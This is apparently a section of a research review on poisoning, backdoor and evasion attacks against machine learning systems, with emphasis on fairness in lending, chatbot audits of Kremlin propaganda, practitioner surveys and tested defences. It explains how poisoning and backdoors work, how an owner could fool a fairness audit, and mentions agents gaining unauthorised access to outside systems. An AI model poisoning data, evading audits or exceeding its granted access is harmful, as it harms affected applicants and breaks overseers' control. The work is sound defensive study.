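People outside Microsoft corrupted its chatbot Tay by talking to it. Microsoft released Tay on 23 March 2016 for anyone to talk to on Twitter, Kik or GroupMe, and the bot picked up language from those conversations. CNN (2016) reported that in less than a day it was praising Hitler and posting hatred of Jews and feminists. Microsoft called the incident a "coordinated attack".

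The chatbot Tay has become a standard example of data poisoning. Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, write that Tay retrained itself on the harmful tweets it had received. But CNN also reported that users got Tay to post whatever they wrote by telling it to "repeat after me". Those posts required no poisoned training data, because a bot can copy a sentence without learning from it. Neither account separates the copied posts from the learned ones, so Tay is weaker evidence for poisoning than its reputation suggests.

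Conventional security controls had little to detect, because the users who abused Microsoft's chatbot Tay sent ordinary messages from valid accounts. Microsoft said it had prepared for many kinds of abuse, so the users did get past some safeguards, as in an attack on a bias mitigation. However, Tay did not approve or refuse anyone, and Microsoft had not reported narrowing a gap between groups that the users could then have reopened.

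Attacks on Gmail's spam filter are a clearer case of attempted poisoning. The filter learns from users who report that a message in their spam folder is not spam. Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, wrote that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly reported huge amounts of spam as "not spam" to skew the filter. Google saw at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. The spammers needed many email accounts but no access to Google's computers. Bursztein did not say whether any attempt let more spam through, and the attackers had no reason to single out a group of recipients.

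Attackers also use such reports against legitimate people and content. In 2017, according to Bursztein, users of the message board 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings to lower the CNN app's score in Google's and Apple's app stores, and a seller on a black market discussed how to use Google to eliminate a competitor. Attackers could use the same method against a protected group. Suppose a social network trains its moderation model on user complaints, and a campaign files false complaints about posts by members of a religious minority. The model may learn to remove more of their posts. If the network then corrects for bias using the same complaints as labels, it will count the harmless posts as abusive. Bursztein reports no such campaign, but the attackers he describes already have the accounts and experience to run one.

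Evading malware filters has become a business. Bursztein describes underground services that test a malicious file against all antivirus programs, and others that disguise a file until no program detects it. This is the best-established use of adversarial inputs outside laboratories, and it is unrelated to how a model treats groups of people.

### Websites written for chatbots

The Pravda network consists of about 150 pro-Kremlin websites. They mostly copy Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). The American Sunlight Project, a research group, warned in February 2025 that the network seemed to be aimed at chatbots more than at human readers. A publisher can reach a chatbot by putting pages on the web, without breaking into the AI company's systems. A chatbot with a search function may find the pages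 while preparing an answer, or a developer may collect them as training data.

Audits have produced very different estimates of how well this works. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported in March 2025 that chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of answers. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) put 13 questions to four chatbots, repeated them from two countries, and found false claims in only 5% of answers. InternetUA's *ШІ відтворює російські фейки* (2026) summarises results that the British think tank Demos published in July 2026 on claims by the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a sanctioned Russian organisation. The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs*, published in October 2026, reports the highest figures.

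| Audit | What the researchers asked about | Answers that repeated or supported the claims |
|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, 2025 | False claims from the Pravda network | 33% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, 2025 | Kremlin claims, some widely debunked and some obscure (416 answers) | 5% |
| Demos, 2026 | Claims by one sanctioned organisation (3,000 answers, five models) | About 17% |
| GDI, 2026 | Contested topics with little mainstream coverage (128 answers from each of two models) | 70% and 71% |

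The choice of questions probably explains much of the spread. GDI deliberately picked topics that reputable media had hardly covered, where a chatbot that searches the web finds little except propaganda. Alyukov and colleagues found the same weakness on a smaller scale. Chatbots cited Pravda sites in 34 of 416 answers, and all 34 were responses to either narrow questions that closely matched Pravda stories or NewsGuard's very specific prompts. Alyukov and colleagues also criticise NewsGuard for counting claims that a chatbot had mentioned only to dispute.

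The newest and largest study supports the lower estimates. In *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, Greene and Shapiro (2026) built a large-scale system for auditing chatbots and found that leading ones repeat and cite Kremlin propaganda much less than earlier work had suggested. The rate was even lower for general questions about Ukraine. When the chatbots did give the Kremlin's view, they questioned it more than half the time.

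Alyukov and colleagues conclude that gaps in reliable coverage, rather than manipulation, explain most of what they saw. Their evidence cannot fully separate the two, because a propagandist who wanted to influence chatbots would do best to write about subjects nobody else covers, and that material would then appear only in answers to narrow questions. Alyukov and colleagues accept that someone may create such gaps on purpose.

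The evidence on training data is more limited. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) examined Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers train on. The archive held 37 articles from the English-language Pravda site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later, or about 0.002% of the roughly two billion items in a single monthly release. To test whether a model had learned from propaganda, the researchers gave Meta's Llama 3.1 the first sentence of an article by the Russian broadcaster RT about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine and let it continue. The model reproduced the article almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times.

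They could not run this test on the Pravda network, because most of its content is newer than the model's training data. Another Russian operation had nearly 10,000 pages in the archive, but the model reproduced none of the text they tried. A Chinese network's pages loaded their text through JavaScript, which Common Crawl's crawler does not run, so the archive stored the pages without their text.

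DFRLab nevertheless concludes that propaganda has already compromised training data. It cites the gibberish experiment by Souly and colleagues, who did not test whether 250 articles could change a model's output about a war that thousands of other articles cover. DFRLab also says that only full retraining can remove such content, but Graf and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning removed much of a planted preference from small models.

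These audits counted false claims, mostly about Ukraine, but did not examine whether chatbots treated Ukrainians, or any other group of users, worse as a result.

### Agents and the incidents of 2026

Many newer reports involve AI agents with access to email, files and code. Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Predictable Paths*, collected the views of 23 experts on how to report such incidents. The paper lists several recent flaws with official identifiers, including ShareLeak in Microsoft's Copilot Studio and one called Reprompt, both catalogued in 2026. An identifier means that someone found a weakness, which attackers may never have used. The paper also mentions cases at OpenAI and Anthropic in which agents gained unauthorised access to outside systems, but these were not attacks on a model.

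The same experts say that the academic literature on attacks against machine learning is large, but that relatively few attacks have been documented in deployed systems. Attackers overwhelmingly prefer phishing, stolen passwords and compromised suppliers, which are cheaper and more reliable than attacks tailored to a model. This agrees with Raff and colleagues, who argue that most companies face little risk from such tailored attacks.

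### What practitioners report

Companies do not publish every attack, so researchers have also asked practitioners in confidence. For *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives*, Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020) interviewed the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for security, sometimes the same person, at each of 28 organisations. Of the 25 organisations that gave a usable answer, 22 said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine learning systems. The paper's introduction gives this as 25 out of 28, apparently by mistake.

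These organisations still put traditional threats first. One security analyst named targeted phishing and malware as the main concern and called attacks on models "futuristic". Only six organisations were ready to assign staff to the problem. Ten said poisoning was the attack that would hurt them most, and a financial technology company said it feared inappropriate recommendations like Tay's. Many security analysts assumed that popular machine learning libraries were already safe from manipulation, and some organisations expected their cloud provider to protect them.

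The sample leaned towards organisations that should have been well prepared. Eighteen had more than 1,000 employees, 22 worked in sensitive fields such as banking, health care, government and cybersecurity, and none were start-ups. The results are also almost seven years old, so companies have had time to buy tools and train staff.

Two years later, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, sent an anonymous questionnaire to practitioners and received 139 replies. Twenty-four respondents (17.3%) said that someone had circumvented one of their AI systems or workflows. Only five of the 24 described attacks on a model. Six described data breaches, four described ordinary computer crime, such as intruders using the company's machines to mine cryptocurrency, and nine gave no description or one too vague to classify.

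Three of those five were cases of evasion. Two concerned recognition errors in self-driving vehicles, and the people who reported them doubted that anyone had caused the errors on purpose. In the third, job seekers sent large numbers of applications to learn what a recruitment system favoured. The other two were cases of poisoning. One respondent said only that someone had retrained systems to give false outputs. The other case came from a company whose partner had assigned employees to label training data. The labellers felt threatened by automation and stalled or sabotaged the work, which harmed the models.

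Like the hypothetical lender's contractor, these labellers had permission to enter the labels. The reply does not mention effects on particular groups, and the labellers apparently wanted the models to fail altogether.

Few participants connected attacks with fairness. Among some 70 replies explaining why poisoning mattered, the worry that it could introduce bias came up three times. The most common reason for dismissing poisoning, given 14 times, was that outsiders could not reach the training data. A lender might give the same reason and overlook that its brokers can influence that data.

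In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) surveyed 271 practitioners about who could access their data and models. Training data was publicly accessible for 6.6% and "not accessible" for 71.6%, but this referred only to the finished dataset. Of those who answered "not accessible", 47.1% used no data from public sources, but 10% got more than three-quarters of their data there. An attacker could alter that data at its source without access to the company's copy.

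Grosse and colleagues compared their survey with an overview of 16 poisoning papers, 13 of which assumed the attacker could alter between 10% and 30% of the training data. Few companies in the survey drew that share of their data from public sources. They tended to use either a great deal of public data or none. The two experiments that defeated fairness training in small classifiers mostly assumed a rate of 10%, which may be unusual among companies. Backdoors in published models look more relevant, because 48.1% of participants fine-tuned models from a third party.

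Only 4.8% of the participants in Grosse and colleagues' survey, or about 13 people, worked in finance or insurance, too few to draw conclusions about lenders. The researchers estimate a margin of error of about 6 percentage points, but that calculation assumes a random sample, and they recruited through social media, personal contacts and online communities for machine learning. Most participants worked for employers headquartered in Europe or North America.

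Recent surveys are smaller. One that Kakkad and colleagues published in February 2026 has 12 participants, some of whom were recruited at a conference in 2023. Participants with a security education were more concerned about attacks on models, while an education in machine learning made no clear difference. With so few participants, one or two different answers could change that result. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, an August 2026 interview study of staff who monitor company networks for attacks, covered risks specific to language models. According to the paper, the interviewers had to present five of these risks themselves, including model drift, in which performance slowly gets worse, because the participants were security experts who did not necessarily know machine learning. The people most likely to receive the first warning of a poisoned model may therefore not know what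 to look for.

Respondents to all of these surveys could report only the attacks they had noticed. In 2023, Grosse and colleagues asked participants to rate how easily they would detect an attack, on a scale from 1 to 100. The answers spread evenly around 50, as if people were guessing, and the researchers left them out of the analysis. Who chooses to respond may also bias the results. People who care about security are more likely to answer, which could inflate the number of reported attacks, but companies that have suffered an attack may stay silent. In the 2022 survey, nine people declined after seeing the questionnaire because they felt they knew too little or thought the topic did not apply to them, and one declined because of confidentiality. The percentages describe the people who replied and cannot be taken as the rate of attacks across all companies.

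The surveys also do not show whether anyone at these organisations is responsible for both security and fairness. Kumar and colleagues interviewed developers and security staff but no one whose job was to prevent discrimination. If separate teams handle security and fairness, a security team could know about a sabotaged batch of labels and never ask how it affected women.

### Why an attack on fairness could go unrecorded

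None of these incidents, whether from the news or from a questionnaire, is a confirmed case of an attacker removing or defeating a bias mitigation in a deployed system. This is weak evidence that nobody has done it, because AI security incidents are rarely documented. *When Your AI Becomes a Target* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2024) covers 32 incidents, drawn from earlier reports and newly collected ones. Many of them resulted from neglect of ordinary security and privacy practices, and an attack on fairness would be harder to notice than most of them.

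One reason is that many operators do not know which group each person belongs to. Suppose a lender receives 1,000 applications a month, 700 from men and 300 from women, and approves 60% of each. A poisoned model then cuts the women's rate to 45%. Total approvals fall from 600 to 555, which a weaker economy could easily explain. The lender would see the 15-point gap between men and women only if it recorded applicants' sex. Even a lender with this data will miss the change if it tested the model for fairness only before launch.

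An operator that finds a gap still has to work out the cause. One participant in Grosse and colleagues' 2022 survey described a badly configured filter whose effect looked like poisoning. Because of the filter, a single family of malware became so common in the training data that the retrained model performed worse than the previous one. A lender would face the same uncertainty if women's scores fell. The applicants might have changed, the records might be wrong by accident, or a broker might have selected them deliberately. Unless someone compares the records from each supplier, the lender will probably attribute the fall to drift and retrain the model.

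The EU's AI Act requires companies to keep the logs of high-risk systems for at least six months, but Pustozerova and colleagues warn that this period may end before anyone recognises slow tampering. The problem is worse for loans, because a default can take two years to show. A lender that deletes its logs after six months would lose them before it could compare its predictions with repayments.

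Reporting rules also fit attacks on fairness poorly. Pustozerova and colleagues explain that security reports are usually designed for cases where an attacker exploits a weakness and the operator suffers the harm. Reports about failures of AI systems, such as biased outputs, start from harm to other people and need not involve an attacker. An attack on fairness fits neither pattern, so a company could file it as bias without mentioning the attacker, or as tampering without mentioning the people harmed. *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024), which proposes a standard format for AI security incidents, notes that organisations had no guidance on how to describe them.

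Article 73 of the AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, has applied since 2 August 2026, but amendments have postponed the main requirements for high-risk uses such as credit scoring to 2 December 2027. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that a compromised system does not trigger the reporting duty unless harm results. The Act counts breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights as serious incidents, so unlawful discrimination could qualify. But a lender that found false records in a broker's data before retraining its model would not have to report them, and other lenders that bought from the same broker would not hear about them.

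Companies may also keep incidents quiet to protect trade secrets or their reputation. Pustozerova and colleagues suggest learning from European aviation, where reporting certain incidents is compulsory, but the authorities remove identifying details and people who report are protected from punishment. This might ease a lender's fear of bad publicity, but it would not remove the legal risk, because reporting that an attacker had made the model refuse creditworthy women would also mean admitting that the lender had refused them.

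## Tests of defences

Few incidents become public, so a lender has to rely mainly on laboratory tests to choose its defences. Most of these tests used the same Adult and COMPAS data as the attacks. The best-performing defences needed something many organisations lack, such as records that no attacker could have altered.

### Training with a few trusted records

*FR-Train* (Roh, Lee and colleagues, 2020) presented an early method for making a model both fair and resistant to poisoning. In its opening example of ten imaginary loan applicants, two false labels lowered an ordinary model's accuracy from 100% to 90% and a fair model's from 80% to 60%. Fairness training can overcorrect when false labels make the data look more biased.

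FR-Train trains the classifier against two discriminators. The fairness discriminator predicts each person's protected attribute from the classifier's prediction, and the classifier is trained to make this difficult. The robustness discriminator compares training records that carry the classifier's predictions with trusted records that carry correct labels. If poisoned data has distorted the predictions, this discriminator can tell the two sets apart, and training adjusts the classifier's predictions until the discriminator no longer can. FR-Train also uses this discriminator's output to give suspicious training records less weight.

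In the main tests, the attacker flipped the labels of 10% of the training records, all from one sex and chosen to reduce accuracy as much as possible. The trusted set was 5% the size of the training data. The table shows the results on Adult. The approval ratio is the lower group's approval rate divided by the higher group's, so 1 means equal rates.

| Method | Approval ratio, clean data | Approval ratio, poisoned data | Accuracy, clean data | Accuracy, poisoned data |
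|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.19 | 84.7% | 81.9% |
| Fairness constraints | 0.83 | 0.74 | 82.6% | 80.1% |
| Fairness discriminator only | 0.85 | 0.76 | 76.7% | 56.3% |
| FR-Train | 0.83 | 0.85 | 82.4% | 80.9% |

FR-Train's advantage was less clear on COMPAS. It reached 67.0% accuracy on the poisoned data, but an older fairness method reached 67.1% with almost the same approval ratio. When Roh and colleagues repeated the test with ten random starting points, FR-Train averaged only 65.3% accuracy.

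To create the trusted set, the researchers paid online workers 3 cents an answer to judge whether a person would reoffend or earned over 50,000 dollars, and averaged up to 11 answers per person. On the Adult income dataset, these labels worked nearly as well as the true ones. A lender with 8,000 training records would need about 400 trusted ones in the same proportion. But workers who judge loan applicants from a form may share prejudices about who repays, and the lender would then train its model to match those prejudices.

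### An attack built for fair classifiers

The attacker in those tests could only flip labels. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Fair Classification against Poisoning Attacks*, designed a stronger attack, F-Attack, which invents whole records, including the protected attribute. It solves

$$\min_{w \in H_{\text{fair}}}\ \max_{D_p \subseteq F}\ L(w;\ D_c \cup D_p)$$

As before, $D_c$ is the clean data, $D_p$ is the poison and $L$ is the training loss. $H_{\text{fair}}$ is the set of models $w$ that meet the fairness limit on clean data. $F$ is the set of records the attacker may add, all within a fixed distance of the average record with the same label.

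The attacker keeps a model, finds the permitted record that the model gets most wrong, and adds it to the poison. The attacker then adjusts the model to fit all the data better, with a penalty for unfairness on the clean records, and repeats the search. A developer who trains on the resulting data should end up with a model that is either inaccurate or unfair.

Xu and colleagues first tested two standard ways of cleaning data. The nearest-neighbour filter removes records far from their fifth-nearest neighbour with the same label. SEVER trains a model and removes records that pull its parameters in an unusual direction. On Adult, with poison equal to 10% of the clean data, the nearest-neighbour filter did more harm than the attack. It lowered accuracy from 76.8% without cleaning to 65.5% when the false records described women, and from 79.3% to 69.5% when they described men.

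The main experiment used a version of Adult with equal numbers of high and low earners. The developer wanted an equal opportunity gap below 5 points. Each cell gives accuracy, followed by the gap in percentage points.

| Defence | No attack | False women added | False men added |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond fairness training | 81.7%, 3.7 | 76.9%, 3.4 | 79.6%, 19.6 |
| SEVER | 81.2%, 4.0 | 77.8%, 5.5 | 77.3%, 6.3 |
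| Robust optimisation | 80.9%, 4.2 | 77.9%, 4.4 | 79.1%, 5.2 |
| FR-Train | 80.5%, 5.2 | 76.5%, 4.1 | 76.6%, 4.4 |
| Robust Fair Classification | 81.1%, 4.1 | 80.3%, 5.0 | 80.8%, 4.8 |

SEVER removed most of the unfairness caused by the false male records, so it failed mainly on accuracy. FR-Train also kept the fairness gap small but lost about 4 points of accuracy. Robust optimisation, an older method that allows for errors in the recorded group, performed closer to the new defence.

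That new defence, Robust Fair Classification (RFC), examines each combination of label and group separately. Ordinary cleaning tends to miss F-Attack's records because they are close to genuine records with the same label. But they are further from genuine records that share both their label and their group, which is why RFC checks these combinations.

Within each subgroup, RFC finds the direction in which the records vary most and marks the most extreme tenth at each end as suspicious. Two groups and two labels make four subgroups, so there are eight suspicious sets. RFC retrains the fair model eight times, leaving out a different set each time, and scores each model on trusted data by taking its accuracy and subtracting three points for every point by which a group exceeds the fairness limit. It then permanently removes the set whose absence gave the best score and starts another round.

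With 15% poison, RFC still achieved about 80% accuracy, with gaps of 3.7 and 5.3 points. The researchers also tried to evade it by keeping the false records near the centre of their own subgroup. RFC withstood this too, although on Adult the evasive attack again produced only false records of men and had much the same effect as before. On COMPAS, F-Attack barely hurt the undefended model, and RFC was slightly more accurate with 10% poison than without it, so those results are a weak test of the defence.

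Xu and colleagues prove that poisoned records look more suspicious on average than genuine ones if they are far enough from the genuine ones. With ten genuine records for every poisoned one in a subgroup, the required distance is about 3.7 standard deviations. The proof also requires genuine records to outnumber poisoned ones in the subgroup. The COMPAS attack by Chang and colleagues could put 1.4 poisoned records into the smallest subgroup for every genuine one. In one version of the attack, all the poisoned records described real people and had true labels. Nobody appears to have tested RFC against that attack.

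*Stress-Testing ML Pipelines with Adversarial Data Corruption* (2025) describes a harsher test. Its program, SAVAGE, searches for damaging patterns of error, such as wrong labels for a particular kind of person, instead of designing records one by one. It varies which characteristics define the affected people and how many of their records to corrupt, retrains the model each time, and keeps the most damaging patterns. In the fairness tests, it could corrupt 10% of the Adult training data, by flipping labels or by leaving records out as the selective broker does.

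The table gives the equal opportunity gap in points, then the F1 score, which combines the share of high earners the model finds with the share of its high-income predictions that are correct. An ordinary model scored 0.56 on clean data.

| Method | Wrong labels | Missing records |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 22, F1 0.32 | 22, F1 0.38 |
| Reweighing | 49, F1 0.21 | 36, F1 0.33 |
| Learning fair representations | 1, F1 0.01 | 1, F1 0.01 |
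| Fair Sampler, designed for label errors | 6, F1 0.20 | not tested |
| Fair Shift, designed for changed correlations | not tested | 13, F1 0.35 |

Reweighing left a larger gap than no correction did. Learning fair representations, which re-encodes the records to hide group membership, seemed almost perfectly fair because the model classified hardly anyone in either group as a high earner. The two specialised methods reduced the gap but could not restore accuracy. This version of the Adult dataset had only three columns, which may have left the models little else to learn from.

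### How filters remove genuine people

Another weakness of ordinary filters is that they treat unusual records as suspicious, and members of a small group may be unusual only because there are few of them. *FairOD* (2020) showed that a smaller group's outlier scores rose as the difference in group sizes grew. Suppose 50 of a lender's good borrowers live on pensions and thousands live on salaries. A real pensioner's record may look as odd as a fake one, and if the filter removes both, the next model has even fewer pensioners to learn from.

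In *Like Oil and Water* (2025), Panaitescu-Liess, Kaya and colleagues tested EPIc, a defence that removes training images whose effect on the model is unlike that of other images. In one test on celebrity photographs, blond men were the smallest group and backdoored images made up 1% of the training data. EPIc removed genuine images of blond men at a similar rate to backdoored images.

Accuracy on the worst-served group was 40.5% with unmodified EPIc and 54.8% when the researchers stopped it from removing genuine images of small groups. In both cases, the backdoor worked less than 1% of the time and overall accuracy was about 94%. Removing the genuine images therefore did not improve security, and a developer who watched only overall accuracy would not have noticed the harm.

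Some bias corrections make the opposite mistake, treating poisoned records as if they came from small groups. A developer who doesn't know people's groups may train a trial model, assume that the records it gets wrong belong to small groups, and give those records more weight in the final model. On the celebrity photographs, one such method singled out 97% of the blond men but also 99.9% of the poisoned images. The backdoor then worked 97.7% of the time, compared with 0.3% when the researchers kept the poisoned images from getting extra weight.

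Combining filtering with bias correction did not help. Strong filtering removed too many people from small groups, while weak filtering left in poison that the correction then amplified. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues suggest that trusted data with enough people from every group might allow a filter to distinguish poison from small groups' data, but such trusted data is hard to collect.

A filter can keep similar shares of clean records from majority and minority groups. *Picket* (2020), which describes a filter for tabular data, compared these shares on the Adult dataset and a marketing dataset. The difference was below 5 percentage points for most characteristics. A lender can make the same comparison with trusted records before letting a filter delete data.

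### Weighting participants in shared training

In federated learning, the server cannot filter participants' records because it never sees them, but it can decide how much each participant's update counts. It usually gives more weight to participants with more data. FairFed instead favours participants whose equal opportunity gap is close to the average. An attacker who aims for the average gap, rather than the largest possible one, can therefore gain weight while still sending biased updates.

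*Fairis* proposes basing each participant's weight on the size of its gap:

$$\omega_k = \frac{\eta - F_k}{\sum_j (\eta - F_j)}$$

$F_k$ is participant $k$'s gap on a scale from 0 to 1, and $\eta$ is a setting slightly above 1. With $\eta = 1.01$, two banks with gaps of 0.2 would get about 44% of the weight each, and an attacker with a gap of 0.8 would get about 11%. An attacker could offset a low weight by sending a huge update, so the server also shrinks any update longer than a limit $C$. The attacker can then move the shared model by at most $\omega_k C$ per round, a bound that falls as its reported gap rises.

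The researchers tested the rule with three participants, one of them malicious. On Taiwanese credit card data, an attacker who lost only 0.6 points of accuracy got 19.8% of the weight instead of an equal third. But on the Adult dataset, a mild attacker got 34.3%, slightly more than an equal share. The rule can penalise only an attacker whose fairness gap is larger than average, and the honest participants' models were even less fair than the attacker's.

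Giving the attacker less weight also did not reliably make the honest participants' models fairer. Under a strong attack on German credit data, those models had a fairness gap of 36 points with Fairis, 33 with FairFed and 39 with ordinary weighting. On the Adult dataset, Fairis gave the honest participants no advantage.

The attack on FairFed turned out to limit itself. The average that the attacker tries to match includes the attacker's own gap, so repeated matching draws it towards the honest participants' average:

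$$F_0^* = \frac{\sum_{k \neq 0} n_k F_k}{n - n_0}$$

$n_k$ is the size of participant $k$'s data, $n$ is the total, and the attacker is participant 0. If two honest banks of equal size have gaps of 0.1 and 0.2, the attacker settles at 0.15. If both are perfectly fair, the attacker must become fair too. On the German data, the attacker's weight rose only from 34.2% to 34.9%, and its model had about a fifth of the bias it could otherwise have reached. On the other two datasets, the attacker did not match the average in the 16 rounds of training.

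Fairis depends on participants reporting their gaps honestly, and an attacker who sends harmful updates would probably also falsely report a gap of zero. Even if every participant reports honestly, the gap across all of them can be large. Suppose one bank approves all its creditworthy applicants, 99 men and one woman, while another refuses all of its creditworthy applicants, one man and 99 women. Each bank has a gap of zero, but together they approve 99% of the men and 1% of the women.

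The Fairis tests also omit FairTrade, a training method that may be a stronger defence. In the 2025 study of the fairness-constrained attack, FairTrade held the disparity on Adult to 4.9 points, compared with 44.2 for FairFed. The Fairis researchers call a direct comparison with FairTrade the most important experiment missing from their paper.

### Checking the finished system

A lender can also look for the harm itself, whatever caused it. The simplest check is to measure fairness gaps on trusted reference data. In the COMPAS attack by Chang and colleagues, the unfairness showed up only on clean records.

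The sample must be large enough to measure the gap in approval rates between groups. If a model approves 80% of applicants who would repay, a sample of 100 such applicants from each group will usually give the gap to within about 11 percentage points, and 500 from each to within about 5. If older applicants who would repay are 2% of all applicants, a random sample would need about 25,000 people to include 500 of them, so the lender would do better to seek them out. This check can reveal poisoning that affects ordinary applicants, but it will miss a backdoor unless the sample contains the trigger.

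Testing the model alone will miss changes outside it. Testing the whole inference pipeline means sending stored applications through the same forms, software, cut-offs and filters as customers' applications, and comparing the final decisions with those recorded at launch. This would catch a change to a lender's cut-off even if the model's scores stayed the same. Hashmi and colleagues' experiment supports this approach, because tampering with activations caused bias that appeared in the running service but not in the stored model. The tester can add altered copies of applications, for instance with debts merged, to see how easily applicants can change a decision. The lender must keep all these test applications out of its next training set.

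An owner or attacker who recognises an auditor's questions can mislead the audit by answering them differently from real applications. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (Ajarra and Basu, September 2026) describes an audit that tolerates some false answers. The auditor picks a person from each group and asks which of them the model favours, if any. She keeps a list of possible patterns of bias and asks only questions whose answers would rule some of them out. To guard against false answers, she asks about many similar pairs of people and takes the most common answer.

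Let $p$ be the chance that the owner falsifies an answer and $\rho$ the chance that the true answer for a similar pair is different. The chance of a misleading answer is then at most

$$\beta = p + \rho - p\rho$$

The method works if $\beta$ is below one half. Ajarra and Basu treat this as guaranteed when $p$ and $\rho$ are each below one half, but $p = 40\%$ and $\rho = 20\%$ give 52%. The number of similar pairs for each question is

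$$R = \left\lceil \frac{2}{(1-2\beta)^2}\,\ln\frac{2N}{\delta} \right\rceil$$

where $N$ is the number of questions and $\delta$ is the accepted chance of failure. For 1,000 questions and a 5% chance of failure, the auditor needs 34 pairs per question if 10% of answers are misleading, and 530 if 40% are. The whole audit would then take 530,000 answers, which few companies would willingly provide.

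The experiments were small but encouraging. On a simple COMPAS model where the owner could falsify 40% of answers, the error in the measured demographic parity gap rose only from 1.9 to 2.1 points, and the owner did not hide the bias in any of five runs. The error of an audit that tried to reconstruct the model rose from zero with an honest owner to 7.4 points under attack, and the owner hid the bias in a fifth of the runs. An older audit's error rose from 3 to 5 points when the owner falsified at most 12% of answers.

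An owner could defeat the new audit by answering every question from a separate, fair model, because every answer could then be false. Regulators can make this harder by sending questions through ordinary customer accounts.

### Records of origin, signatures and rollback

Conventional security measures can also protect data, models and settings, but nobody appears to have measured how well they prevent attacks on fairness.

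Records of data origin show who supplied each training record, when it arrived and who changed it. Like logs, they would not stop a broker's false files but would help the lender find them later. The lender could also retrain the model without each supplier's data in turn to see whose data lowers women's scores. Records of data origin do not protect against adversarial inputs or changed cut-offs.

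Adoption of these defences is patchy. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (October 2026) notes that Hugging Face, the largest public collection of models, holds more than two million. It cites research that lists origin records and integrity checks among the unresolved problems for language models, and other research that found developers often keep poor track of which models theirs depend on.

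Model signing, which lets users verify who released a model and whether anyone has changed it since, has made more visible progress. According to the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), public model collections otherwise give no sign that an uploaded model matches the one its developer trained. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) presented a common signature format in June 2025.

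NVIDIA now signs all the models in its NGC catalogue when it publishes them. OpenSSF reports that Google's Kaggle has tried signing models automatically during upload. In March 2026 an industry group, the Coalition for Secure AI (2026), issued guidance for companies that produce or use models, with maturity levels for adopting signatures. These efforts mostly concern publishers, but a signature protects a lender only if the lender checks it.

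A valid signature, like a matching hash, rules out a swapped or edited model file. It does not rule out poisoning or a backdoor introduced before the file was signed, or a change to the prompt or cut-off. A dishonest developer can also sign a backdoored model.

The lender can protect cut-offs and prompts by storing them with the model, under the same approval rules, and having the software refuse any version without two approvals. The approval record should explain why the cut-offs differ between groups. An automatic fairness test after every change would catch some mistakes that reviewers miss. xAI promised stricter review of Grok's prompt after the 2025 incident, but one company's promise is weak evidence of what other companies do. These protections do not stop poisoned data or crafted applications, and two dishonest approvers could still bypass them.

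Rollback means returning to an earlier model or setting. It quickly reverses a change to a cut-off or prompt if the lender has kept the old version. For poisoned data, the lender must also know when the attack began. If a broker has sent false files for a year and the lender retrains every quarter, the last three or four models may all be affected. An older model may also be out of date. Rollback does not stop an adversarial input that also fools the older model.

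### Which pairs researchers have tested

In the table, "tested" means researchers tried the defence or check against that kind of attack and measured a fairness gap, accuracy for separate groups or, where stated, another bias. "Untested" means the defence or check could plausibly help, and a dash means it does not address the attack. The table omits randomised classifiers and other methods known mainly from proofs.

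| Defence | Poisoned data or updates | Backdoor | Adversarial input | Changed model, setting or service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FR-Train | Tested: small gap, some loss of accuracy | Untested | – | – |
| RFC | Tested: small gap, little loss of accuracy | Untested | – | – |
| Ordinary outlier filters | Tested: smaller gap, loss of accuracy | Tested on images: blocked, but small groups suffered | – | – |
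| Fairis | Tested: mixed results | Untested | – | – |
| Backdoor removal in language models | – | Tested on attitudes to topics, not groups: partial success | – | – |
| Adversarial training with a fairness budget | – | – | Tested: gap stayed near 9 points | – |
| Fairness test on trusted data | Tested: reveals the gap | Tested: misses it without the trigger | Tested: misses it unless inputs are altered | Untested: model changes only |
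| Test of the running service | Untested | Untested: needs the trigger | Untested: needs altered inputs | Tested on activations: reveals the gap |
| Corruption-tolerant audit | Untested | Untested: needs the trigger | – | Tested on false answers: small rise in error |
| Records of data origin | Untested: help trace the source | Untested: help trace poisoned data | – | – |
| Signed models | – | Untested: only if planted after signing | – | Untested: model file only |
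| Protected cut-offs and prompts | – | – | – | Untested |
| Rollback | Untested: needs a clean version | Untested: needs a clean version | – | Untested |
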